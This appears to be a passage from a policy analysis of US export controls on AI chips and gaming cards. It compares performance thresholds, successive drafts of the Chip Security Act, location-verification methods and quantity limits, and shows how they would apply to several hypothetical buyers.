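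BIS later included memory bandwidth in a numerical limit. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case review of licence applications for China and Macau if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is below both limits. Chips below the limits still need a licence, because the limits only affect how BIS reviews the application.

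Adding measures to a rule helps only if they cover what makes a chip useful. Nvidia reduced connection speed in the H800 but kept its computing power, and reduced computing power in the H20 but kept its memory and connections. Each time, it cut the quantity that the rule limited and kept most of the others. Chipmakers would likely respond the same way to a tracking regime with a published formula, particularly if registration makes a product harder to sell.

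A numerical limit in the export rules can work well for gaming cards. The RTX 5090 D has as many graphics cores as the RTX 5090 but 29% less AI performance, so gamers lose little while an AI company gets a weaker card. The limit gave Nvidia a reason to separate gaming from AI use, which the chip's design alone had not done.

### The case for exempting gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that an international system could probably exempt gaming cards. They also consider registering the cards or banning the sale of powerful ones to consumers. In their system, powerful AI chips would carry an extra processor that could prove how their owners had used them, and a registry would list data-centre chips that lacked this processor.

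They concede that Nvidia's leading gaming cards are "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its leading data-centre chips and are arguably more cost-effective. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and provides 0.42 H100-equivalents, which works out to about $4,700 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 costs roughly $30,000. Even for the arithmetic common in training, which the gaming card runs at half speed, matching an H100's computing power on paper costs about $9,400. These figures leave out the extra servers, electricity and networking that a large number of gaming cards would need.

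Aarne and Petrie say that major companies do not exploit this price advantage, for legal and practical reasons. One legal obstacle is the licence for Nvidia's GeForce driver, the software that operates its gaming cards. At the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the licence to forbid use in data centres except for blockchain processing. Unlike smugglers, large cloud companies have good reason to comply, because they depend on Nvidia for their data-centre chips.

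The practical obstacles to using gaming cards in servers are also smaller for some buyers than for others. Gaming cards have less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips, and they usually have bulky coolers that fit badly into servers. By 2025, Chinese workshops were selling RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24 and with coolers suited to servers. These cards still lack fast links, but each can hold a larger model. The trade suggests that buyers who cannot easily get data-centre chips will put up with the inconvenience of using gaming cards.

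Aarne and Petrie doubt that enough consumer cards exist for a stockpile that could compete with those of frontier developers, and they expect a buyer to become more conspicuous as its share of the supply grows. This argument is convincing for frontier training, since a buyer would need almost 1.6 million RTX 5090s to match the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to xAI. It is less convincing for a training run of 10^25 operations, which in theory would need only about 750 cards, too few for anyone to notice in the worldwide market.

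Their exemption would also require governments to make reasonable efforts to limit how useful the cards are for large-scale computing and to stop anyone from collecting them for a cluster. They suggest, for example, asking distributors for proof that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. If inspectors checked one card in every thousand, a buyer of 3,000 cards would have a 95% chance of having at least one in the sample, and a buyer of 750 would have a 53% chance. Nearly all gamers would avoid these checks, but shops would still have to keep records of who bought each card.

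Another proposal is a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking, which would encourage makers to sell more limited products. Game consoles are already limited in this way, because they make it difficult to run arbitrary software. The tax would not put buyers' names in a database, but it would raise prices for students and researchers who use gaming cards for legitimate computing.

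A few cards could still help a malicious user adapt or run an existing model. Aarne and Petrie consider this a limited danger if their system keeps the weights of powerful models (the numbers a model learns in training) from such people. But that protection does not apply to models whose developers publish the weights, and a user may need only a few gaming cards to adapt or run those.

If small amounts of computing power turned out to be a serious threat, governments could hardly recall the millions of gaming cards already in people's homes. Aarne and Petrie conclude that restricting new sales would then achieve little and would not justify the burden on trade and ordinary users. But the same difficulty is a reason to act early, because each year of unrecorded sales adds to the number of cards that would be hard to recall. A rule for new cards would also become more effective as old cards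 break and newer ones outperform them, though too slowly to help in an emergency.

The strength of their case depends mostly on the regime's purpose. They assume an international agreement whose members generally act in good faith, with inspections of data centres and intelligence agencies looking for violations. US export controls operate without China's agreement, and American inspectors cannot freely visit Chinese data centres. A large stock of gaming cards in China would therefore be harder to find than they expect, and the United States would object to it even if it were far too small for frontier training.

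### What each test misses

A test based on whether a chip is designed for data centres covers data-centre chips with modest computing power. The L4 has only 12% of the H100's TPP, but it fits easily into servers, and companies can install thousands of them. A threshold of 4,800 TPP, or even 2,000, would exclude it. A threshold of 1,600 would cover it, along with the RTX 4070 and every more powerful gaming card.

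A power test covers powerful chips whatever their label. A design test alone would exempt the RTX 5090 and some workstation cards, which engineers and film studios use for demanding graphics work. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 comes in a Workstation Edition and a Server Edition, with the same silicon and 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the RTX 5090. A test of the intended market, read literally, could cover only the Server Edition, although both editions are well above 4,800 TPP.

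The power test goes out of date faster than the design test. The top gaming card's TPP rose by 27% from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. The next card down, the RTX 5080, has about 3,600 TPP. If it improved at the same rate, its successors would pass the 4,800 limit in two generations, and many more gamers would own a card above it. A regulator would then have to raise the limit regularly or accept a growing number of household entries. The design test needs no such updates, but it leaves out gaming cards even when they become as powerful as an H100.

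3A090 combines the two by setting a higher limit for gaming cards than for data-centre chips. A chip register with the same limits would include the university's eight H100s and the 600 that D buys through its hidden owners. It would also include every RTX 5090, from the one card bought by A, a private person, to the 3,000 that a third party pays for on behalf of E. Raising the limit for gaming cards to 7,000 TPP would exempt every RTX 5090, including E's. A and E buy the same card, so no test of the chip alone can distinguish between them.

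## Which chips the Chip Security Act would leave untracked

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether anyone has illegally moved an exported AI chip to China or another prohibited country. It builds on the 3A090 classification, but its recent text leaves out all gaming cards, even those under 3A090. It also leaves out every chip inside the United States. It sets no minimum quantity for data-centre chips sent abroad, so a single H100 going to a Canadian university would need a check.

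These provisions come from the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, offered in June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Earlier versions treated gaming cards differently.

### How gaming cards dropped out

The original bill of May 2025 covered chips with the export classification 3A090, computers in the matching entry 4A090, and similar goods. It did not mention gaming cards, but the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 both exceed the 4,800 TPP that puts a gaming card in 3A090. Technology news sites reported that the bill would put trackers in gaming cards, which was true of these two models, but most gamers owned slower cards that fall outside 3A090.

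The bill would have applied only when someone exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A gamer in Texas would have had no duties, but a distributor shipping RTX 5090s to Germany would have needed cards with location verification. Even a German who sold a used card to a neighbour might have been affected, because US export law treats a change of user within a foreign country as a transfer.

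A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed the Department of Commerce to limit the law to products marketed for AI data centres. It also provided that nothing in the bill directed Commerce to require checks on other products. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from that August, kept both provisions. Commerce would therefore decide whether gaming cards were tracked.

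Both drafts used only "marketed", which would have made relabelling easier. The June 2026 text uses "designed or marketed", as 3A090 does, and requires Commerce to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

| Version | Products covered | Gaming cards above 4,800 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | export classifications such as 3A090 | covered |
| July and August 2025 | the same, but Commerce may limit them to products marketed for AI data centres | Commerce decides |
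| June 2026 | only products designed or marketed for data centres | excluded |

Under the June text, Commerce could not add gaming cards to this scheme even if a future card matched the H100. It would have to use its other export-control powers, which the text leaves intact, or ask Congress to change the law.

### Products near the line

The exclusion applies to chips, and products containing them, that were not designed or marketed for data centres. Suppose a manufacturer builds eight RTX 5090s, which Nvidia designed for games, into a rack server designed for a data centre. Read literally, the text applies the check to the server but not to the cards. A buyer could avoid the check by importing loose cards and assembling the servers abroad.

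The test is similarly unclear for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, whose workstation and server editions use the same silicon. Commerce might argue that Nvidia designed the silicon for both markets, but the text does not specify whether the test applies to the silicon or to the finished card.

The definition refers to data-centre use in general, but a later clause says that nothing directs Commerce to require checks on products outside *AI* data-centre use. A data-centre chip sold only for processing video would fit the definition, yet Commerce might not have to require checks on it.

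The June text is broader than the earlier drafts in one respect. It extends to items that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in the listed classifications, whereas the earlier drafts extended only to similar classifications. Commerce could perhaps use this wording to cover a data-centre chip like the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just outside 3A090.

### Other chips outside the scheme

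Huizenga's June text excludes central processors, the general-purpose chips that run a computer's operating system, even if they are made for data centres or exceed the 3A090 limits. It does not exclude graphics processors "or similar products", so a chip that combines a central processor with a graphics processor would probably still need a check.

The Act also excludes chips for network switches if their main function is to route traffic. These chips do little computing, but a large AI cluster needs many of them to connect its processors, so the exclusion would leave out a warning sign similar to Jones's bulk purchases of network cards.

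The Act's largest exclusion is probably chips inside the United States. This exclusion makes sense for a law against smuggling to China, since most American owners have no reason to send their chips there. But it makes the Act nearly useless for finding out who could train a dangerous model, because several of the largest AI developers have much of their computing power in the United States.

Under the Act, a smuggler could also buy data-centre chips from an American reseller, who would not have to arrange any check, and then export them illegally. Nvidia might build the software needed for checks into every chip of a model to avoid making two versions, but the software is of little use if the owner does not have to switch it on.

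Chips already abroad would not be covered until someone re-exported them or transferred them to another user. Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. The original bill gave it only 180 days to impose the requirement. If the president signed the law at the end of 2026, chips could therefore be exported without a check for another year. Chips already smuggled into China would also stay unchecked.

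The Act's main requirement covers only the physical diversion of chips. The check has to show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country, and a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely has not moved. Commerce would also have to study how to detect illegal access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule regulates remote rentals through licensing.

### What happens to small buyers

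The Chip Security Act sets no minimum quantity, price or computing power per order. The table shows how it applies to the five hypothetical buyers, depending on whether they buy chips inside the United States or legally import them from there.

| Buyer | Buys in the United States | Imports from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A: one gaming card | no check | no check |
| B: university, 8 data-centre chips | no check | check |
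| C: studio, 200 gaming cards | no check | no check |
| D: hidden owners, 600 data-centre chips in ten orders | no check | check |
| E: third party pays, 3,000 gaming cards | no check | no check on loose cards |

D would gain nothing by splitting its orders, because even one chip would need a check. The university's chips would need checks too, although it has only 8 and no hidden owners. The Act would not cover E's loose cards.

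The June text lets Commerce vary the type of check by region and by party, according to national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, so it could treat B and D differently. A university in Canada might only have to run software, while a new company in Malaysia with undisclosed owners might also have to admit inspectors. The lighter checks would be a partial exemption, but Commerce could instead apply one rule to everyone.

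It is less clear whether Commerce could exempt small orders completely. Under the Act, Commerce "shall require" a check on any covered product that is exported, but only to the extent consistent with the department's recommendations to Congress, which must be feasible and cost-effective. Commerce might conclude that checking single chips costs more than it is worth, but an opponent could reply that Congress would have set a minimum quantity if it had wanted one.

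The power to waive requirements would not help small buyers much, because it is meant for a market full of foreign chips without trackers. Commerce could use it only after finding that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

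### Audits, attestations and location pings

The 2025 drafts required "location verification". The June 2026 text asks for reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. A method could therefore satisfy the law without following every move between permitted countries. The text lists these options:

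- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations, in which a company confirms that it can account for all its chips
- location pings, in which a chip communicates with a trusted server whose position is known
- other methods, or combinations, that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

An audit suits a large data centre better than a small laboratory. If one visit costs $4,000, that is $500 per chip for the university's eight chips and 40 cents per chip for a company with 10,000. The larger site takes longer to inspect, but far less than 1,250 times as long, so its cost per chip is still lower.

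Attestation takes little effort, but only some buyers qualify. The 2025 drafts limited it to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. The June text adds any organisation that Commerce considers reliable, which could include foreign universities. An American company would also have to show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Cloud companies ordinarily do this, but it may be harder for a research group that lends its server to other departments.

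A location ping measures time. The server sends a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server records how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the possible distance:

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's key to another computer near the server.

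CSET says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The formula above converts 20 miles to about a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays affect the estimate. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not two buildings in one city, so a ping would not show that the university had passed its chips to a company across the street.

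For the university, pings are still probably the best option. CSET concluded in September 2026 that they were the cheapest method, and MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade, according to Infobae. Pings require a network connection, so a laboratory that keeps its computers offline to protect medical data, for example, would need an audit or some other arrangement.

### A register that Commerce may choose to keep

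Checking a chip's location does not require a permanent list of owners. Huizenga's June text allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered product. Such a record would be a register of exported data-centre chips. Without it, the Act could lead to separate checks, with the information spread among manufacturers, exporters and cloud companies.

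The drafters seem to have been unsure about this part, since the August 2025 discussion draft still contained a bracketed question about what record the law required. That draft would have required information only from people with an export licence or other authorisation. The June text extends the duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip. Under the June text, a reseller that supplied eight chips to a foreign university might have to give Commerce the university's name.

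The duty to report a suspicious chip has weakened. The 2025 drafts required licence holders to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The June text only allows the final rule to include a duty to report failed checks, after a reasonable time for repairs. A Reuters explainer from early December, published in The Standard as *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, still describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the bureau.

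The difference matters because a failed check could mean that a chip has been smuggled, or only that it is broken or in storage. Commerce would need reports to see whether one buyer's chips kept failing checks, but it would then have to decide how much effort to spend on cases like a university that switched off its only server for the summer.

Buyers in countries such as Malaysia may sometimes prefer tracking to an exemption if it gets them chips faster. The Chip Security Act asks Commerce to consider relaxing export controls for chips that carry security mechanisms, so tracked chips could become easier to import. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that the vice president of an American server company with a hub in Malaysia said he would readily adopt tracking software if it helped customers get approval.

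### Whether the checks would work

The bill's sponsors said in 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

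Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private. He said their reaction during technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more plausible.

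Nvidia had announced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Nvidia said the service could show which country a chip was operating in, according to Wccftech. Customers could choose whether to install it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 removes that choice for foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date, Voltgrid News reported.

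The service uses a small program on each server to report the condition of the chips. Nvidia says that the program cannot change the server's settings and that anyone can inspect its source code. For some chips, the service also offers attestation, a cryptographic proof that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The chip signs measurements of itself, and a remote service compares them with the expected values. These checks run daily or on demand.

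Attestation is available for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. An owner could therefore falsify reports about an H100 more easily than reports about a newer chip. The service does not support gaming cards, so Nvidia's requirement has the same gap for those cards as the Act.

Accounts differ on where the data go, which matters to a foreign cloud company worried about revealing its business to a supplier. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the software sends nothing directly to Nvidia, but Nvidia says the program streams its measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The new requirement may use a different arrangement.

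Fleet Intelligence shows that tracking is possible when the owner cooperates, but the industry's objection is more convincing when the owner does not. A smuggler can remove the program or disconnect the server, and a cloud company could install it on only 900 of its 1,000 chips. Someone then has to notice the missing chips and visit the site. According to Martin, Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it does not expect software to be enough.

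The service is also still small, monitoring about half a per cent of the advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's count, although that count includes other manufacturers' chips. Nvidia's requirement would not cover the university, because it is not a neocloud.

Nvidia also said in October 2026 that authorities and the media had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae. But the alleged cases listed by Epoch AI alone add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, which seems significant.

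### Kill switches and later bills

The original bill gave some reason to worry about a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, because it required Commerce to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work. It also required Commerce to study ways of verifying what a chip is computing. Both requirements were gone by the August 2025 draft.

The June 2026 text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Supporters can therefore answer that the bill is about finding chips, not controlling them. But the wording is weaker than a ban because it doesn't change Commerce's other powers.

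Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter law in 2027, according to Infobae. Operators of advanced processors would need licences, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. An exemption would matter much more to small buyers under such a law, because a buyer whose chip cannot verify its licence may be unable to use it, while one whose chip fails a location check has to answer questions.

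### Status in December 2026

The Act had not become law by early December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add it and two other China-related bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved their inclusion. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that his was the last approval needed, after those of the House and Senate leaders.

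These people expected the combined defence bill within days and said that the three measures had changed little. The bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good. Any single measure could still be removed before the text was final. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove another chip bill from the defence package.

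Eastland describes the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which fits the June text. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim more broadly, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June text would not require an RTX 5090 to be tagged. "Minimal changes" could still include a minimum quantity or a different definition of data-centre products, since either would add only a line.

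## How many chips a buyer may have before US export rules apply

The Chip Security Act has no minimum quantity for chips sent abroad, but US export rules have set quantity limits before. In January 2025 BIS published a rule that gave each foreign company a yearly allowance of chips. In March 2026 the press described a draft rule that would have made reviews lighter for orders below a certain size. Since 19 November 2026 a new rule has limited how much computing power a foreign data centre can provide to companies from China and other restricted countries without a licence.

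The table converts each line into H100s and RTX 5090s by TPP.

| Line | What it adds up | TPP | H100s | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 allowance | shipments to one company in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4,000 |
| March 2026 draft | one order | about 54 million | 3,400 | 8,100 |
| November 2026 limit | computing power open to restricted companies at one data centre or several linked ones | 12 million | 760 | 1,800 |

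The last column is only a conversion, because both rules treat gaming cards separately. For example, a data centre could offer a Chinese company 10,000 RTX 5090 Ds, which fall just outside 3A090, and its total under the November rule would be zero.

### A yearly allowance for each company

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, included a yearly allowance called the Low Processing Performance exception. It let a company outside the arms-embargoed countries receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year without a licence. The White House described this as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At about $30,000 per H100, the allowance was worth about $50 million a year.

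Small buyers would still have had paperwork. JD Supra lists a certification from the buyer, a notice when the buyer reached the yearly maximum, and advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s. A company that bought 150 H100s at a time could have received 1,650 in eleven shipments without advance notice.

For some exports to a list of allied destinations, including Canada, Germany and Japan, the same rule required the buyer to promise not to move the chips, or rent out their computing power, outside the listed destinations. BIS had to receive the promise in advance only if a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. That is nearly 80 times the shipment size that required advance notice under the small allowance.

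A yearly total is harder to check than the size of a shipment. A seller knows how many chips it has delivered to a customer but not how many the customer got from other sellers. If a company ordered 1,500 H100s from each of two distributors, each order would appear to fit within the allowance. Only the buyer, or an agency that saw both sales, could tell that the total was 3,000.

Critics objected that a smuggler could also set up several shell companies and claim an allowance for each. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. Moving that many under the exception would have taken about 390 full yearly allowances, or 130 companies each using its full allowance for three years. That is a lot of companies for one smuggler to set up, but not for all smugglers combined.

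One proposal would have cut the allowance to 200 H100s in riskier countries. Buying 660,000 H100s would then have required 3,300 yearly allowances. A university buying eight chips would not have been affected, but a small cloud company buying 500 would have needed a licence. The cut would have made each shell company less useful, but buyers would still have had a reason to create them.

If the yearly allowance renewed every January, a company could buy 1,700 H100s in December and 1,700 more a few weeks later. Counting purchases over the previous twelve months at each sale would prevent this. But a company that used its full allowance for five years would still own 8,500 H100s, because the exception didn't limit how many chips a buyer could hold in total.

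Nobody knows how many shell companies would have appeared, because the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to the text of the November 2026 rule that formally rescinded it, as reported by The Vanguard USA. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The small-order exception ended with the licensing scheme.

### Lighter review for smaller orders

Under the draft described in March 2026, orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified review, and larger orders would have been subject to stricter requirements.

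The computing power that allows depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two B300 graphics processors with a central processor. National Law Review puts one B300 at 54,000 TPP. If the 1,000 chips in the draft were B300s, the threshold was 54 million TPP, as in the table above. If they were modules, it was 108 million TPP, or about 6,800 H100s.

As with gaming cards, TPP overstates how powerful these chips are for some work, because the B300 gets its highest score from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. At 8 bits, a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 1,000 B300s equal about 2,300 H100s by Epoch AI's method, instead of the 3,400 calculated from TPP.

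A limit per order is the easiest for a seller to apply, because the seller only has to read the quantity on the purchase order and doesn't need to know about earlier purchases or who owns the buyer. It is also the easiest to evade, since a buyer who wants 10,000 chips can place ten orders of 1,000.

A simplified review would have limited the damage, because BIS would still have seen every order and could have noticed ten from one company in the same month. BIS cannot spot such a pattern when small orders need no review. A regulator can therefore set a higher limit for simplified review than for a full exemption.

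The draft never took effect. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a scaled-back diffusion rule that officials might share with industry in September. None of the law firms' summaries of the rule that BIS published in November include tiers by order size.

### A limit on what restricted companies can use

The November rule applies to chips and servers that go to a data centre outside the United States. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. Being aware of a high probability of this counts as knowing. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

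The limit applies to the number of chips restricted companies can use, not the number a data centre owns. A Norwegian data centre with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the limit, while one with only 800 H100s exceeds it by renting them all to that company.

National Law Review converted the limit into numbers of chips for several data-centre models, which BIS had not done. The last row adds the RTX 5090, calculated the same way.

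| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |

Nvidia also sells the B300 in racks of 72. Three racks are just below the limit, and a fourth would exceed it. A limit in TPP therefore allows fewer chips with each new generation, while a limit of "758 chips" would always allow the same number.

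TPP measures speed, not duration of use. Read literally, the rule would require a licence for a data centre to give a Chinese company 1,500 H100s for one day, which is 36,000 chip-hours. Giving the same company 750 H100s for a year would stay below the limit, although it provides 6.6 million chip-hours, more than 180 times as much. Chip-hours would be a better unit for a regime concerned with what a customer can train.

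Separate buildings count together if they are "linked data centers", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by placing 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings and renting both to the same Chinese company.

It is less clear whether the customers count together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the rule does not clearly settle this, and thinks operators will have to measure the total across all their customers. Katten suggests tracking each customer group against the limit, but that alone would not flag the three companies.

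The limit still applies after the sale. If a data centre buys its chips for European customers and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rule does not define "significant", though WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS means the 12 million TPP limit.

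A data centre can also exceed the limit if restricted companies use its computing power only for systems that rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

### An older test with no minimum

A licence may be needed even below 12 million TPP. BIS says a 2023 control applies when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing power. This older test has no minimum quantity. If a Chinese company uses five of the eight H100s in a small data centre, it is the main user.

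The 50% test and the November limit of 12 million TPP set the same threshold in a data centre with 24 million TPP, or about 1,516 H100s. In a smaller data centre, a single restricted customer passes 50% before it reaches the November limit, so the limit adds little for small sites with one large Chinese customer. It matters more in larger data centres, where a single restricted customer reaches the limit before it passes 50%. A Chinese company might rent thousands of chips there and still use only a small part of the site.

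Lawyers dispute that the older control always had this meaning. National Law Review criticises BIS for applying its reading retroactively, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. BIS previously advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service falls outside the export rules. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it clearer authority over rentals, but Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore reject part of the rule before anyone learns whether 12 million TPP was a good limit.

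### Whether 12 million is low

The aim of closing the rental route does not explain why the limit is 12 million TPP rather than 6 million or 24 million, and the law firms report no calculation behind the number. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the limit and on how the total is calculated. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so both could change.

Shavit's run of 10^25 operations would take a year on 314 H100s, so a restricted company with 750 H100s could finish it in about five months. The limit therefore allows training at that scale but keeps such companies far from the frontier, at least at any one data centre.

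The November limit is less than half the 2025 allowance. WilmerHale calls it "notably low" and expects more companies to reach it than would have used up the 2025 allowance. But the November limit counts only what restricted companies can use, while the 2025 allowance counted every chip a company bought. The new limit is therefore stricter for data centres with Chinese customers and much looser for many others. For example, a Polish cloud company buying 5,000 H100s for European customers would have needed a licence or some other authorisation under the 2025 rule, because Poland was not among the listed allies. Under the November rule, it needs none for this purpose.

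Under guidance from May 2025, exporters should look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, a threshold based on electrical power rather than chip count. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could power at most about 8,000 H100s, and fewer once cooling is included. Power is easy to estimate from outside because a data centre needs a grid connection, but it does not show whether the customers are local banks or a Chinese AI developer.

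National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company would reach this limit by renting 800 H100s in Norway, but not by renting 10,000 in Texas.

### Small orders in the five countries

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the November rule also requires a licence for the chips, regardless of how the buyer will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. The law firms' summaries mention no minimum order and no general exemption for gaming cards. The small-order exception of 2025 no longer exists, so a Malaysian university that wants eight H100s appears to need a licence. A shop importing RTX 5090s appears to need one too, unless one of the few remaining exceptions covers them. RTX 5080s don't need a licence under this provision because their TPP is too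 low for 3A090 to cover them.

Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for certain pre-approved entities. Other firms name only the five. This may be partly because the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries.

BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement. A licence for eight chips may be easy to obtain, but the university still has to wait for it.

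The main exemption is for recipients that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in the United States. Katten's detailed explanation, unlike its summary, agrees with Morrison Foerster that the supplier must report these sales to BIS. The report is due on the first business day of the following month and includes, according to National Law Review:

- the parties to the sale and their ultimate parents
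- the destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date.

An American cloud company could send 8,000 H100s to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a nearby university would need one for eight. The exemption makes sense if BIS trusts American companies more and can punish them more easily, but it doesn't show that their chips are less useful to a smuggler. The American company would still need a licence if it provided more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, because that limit has no exception for American operators.

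### The same purchases under different units

None of the three quantity thresholds would stop buyers B, D or E at the time of purchase. The table assumes that gaming cards count.

| Buyer | TPP | 2025 allowance | March 2026 draft | November 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: university, 8 H100s | 0.13 million | within it | lighter review | not reached |
| D: hidden owners, 600 H100s in ten orders | 9.5 million | within it | lighter review | not reached, even if one Chinese company uses every chip |
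| E: third party pays, 3,000 RTX 5090s | 20.1 million | within it | lighter review | exceeded if restricted companies can use 1,790 of the cards at one site |

D could still need a licence for other reasons, for example if it is in Malaysia or if a Chinese company uses more than half of its chips. But D's total is too small to reach any of the quantity limits, so it doesn't need to split its orders. E is a reseller, so the November limit would depend on where its customers put the cards.

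To show the effect of the unit, the next table applies a single limit of 200 H100s, the figure from the proposal to lower the 2025 allowance. It assumes that D's owners spread the ten orders over four companies, with two placing three orders each and two placing two each.

| Unit | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| one order | 8, below | 60, below | 1,270, above |
| one company in a year | 8, below | 180 at most, below | 1,270, above |
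| all companies with the same owner in a year | 8, below | 600, above | 1,270, above |

Counting chips by order catches E but misses D. Counting by company also misses D, because D used more than one company. Counting by owner catches both. The university stays below the limit under all three methods.

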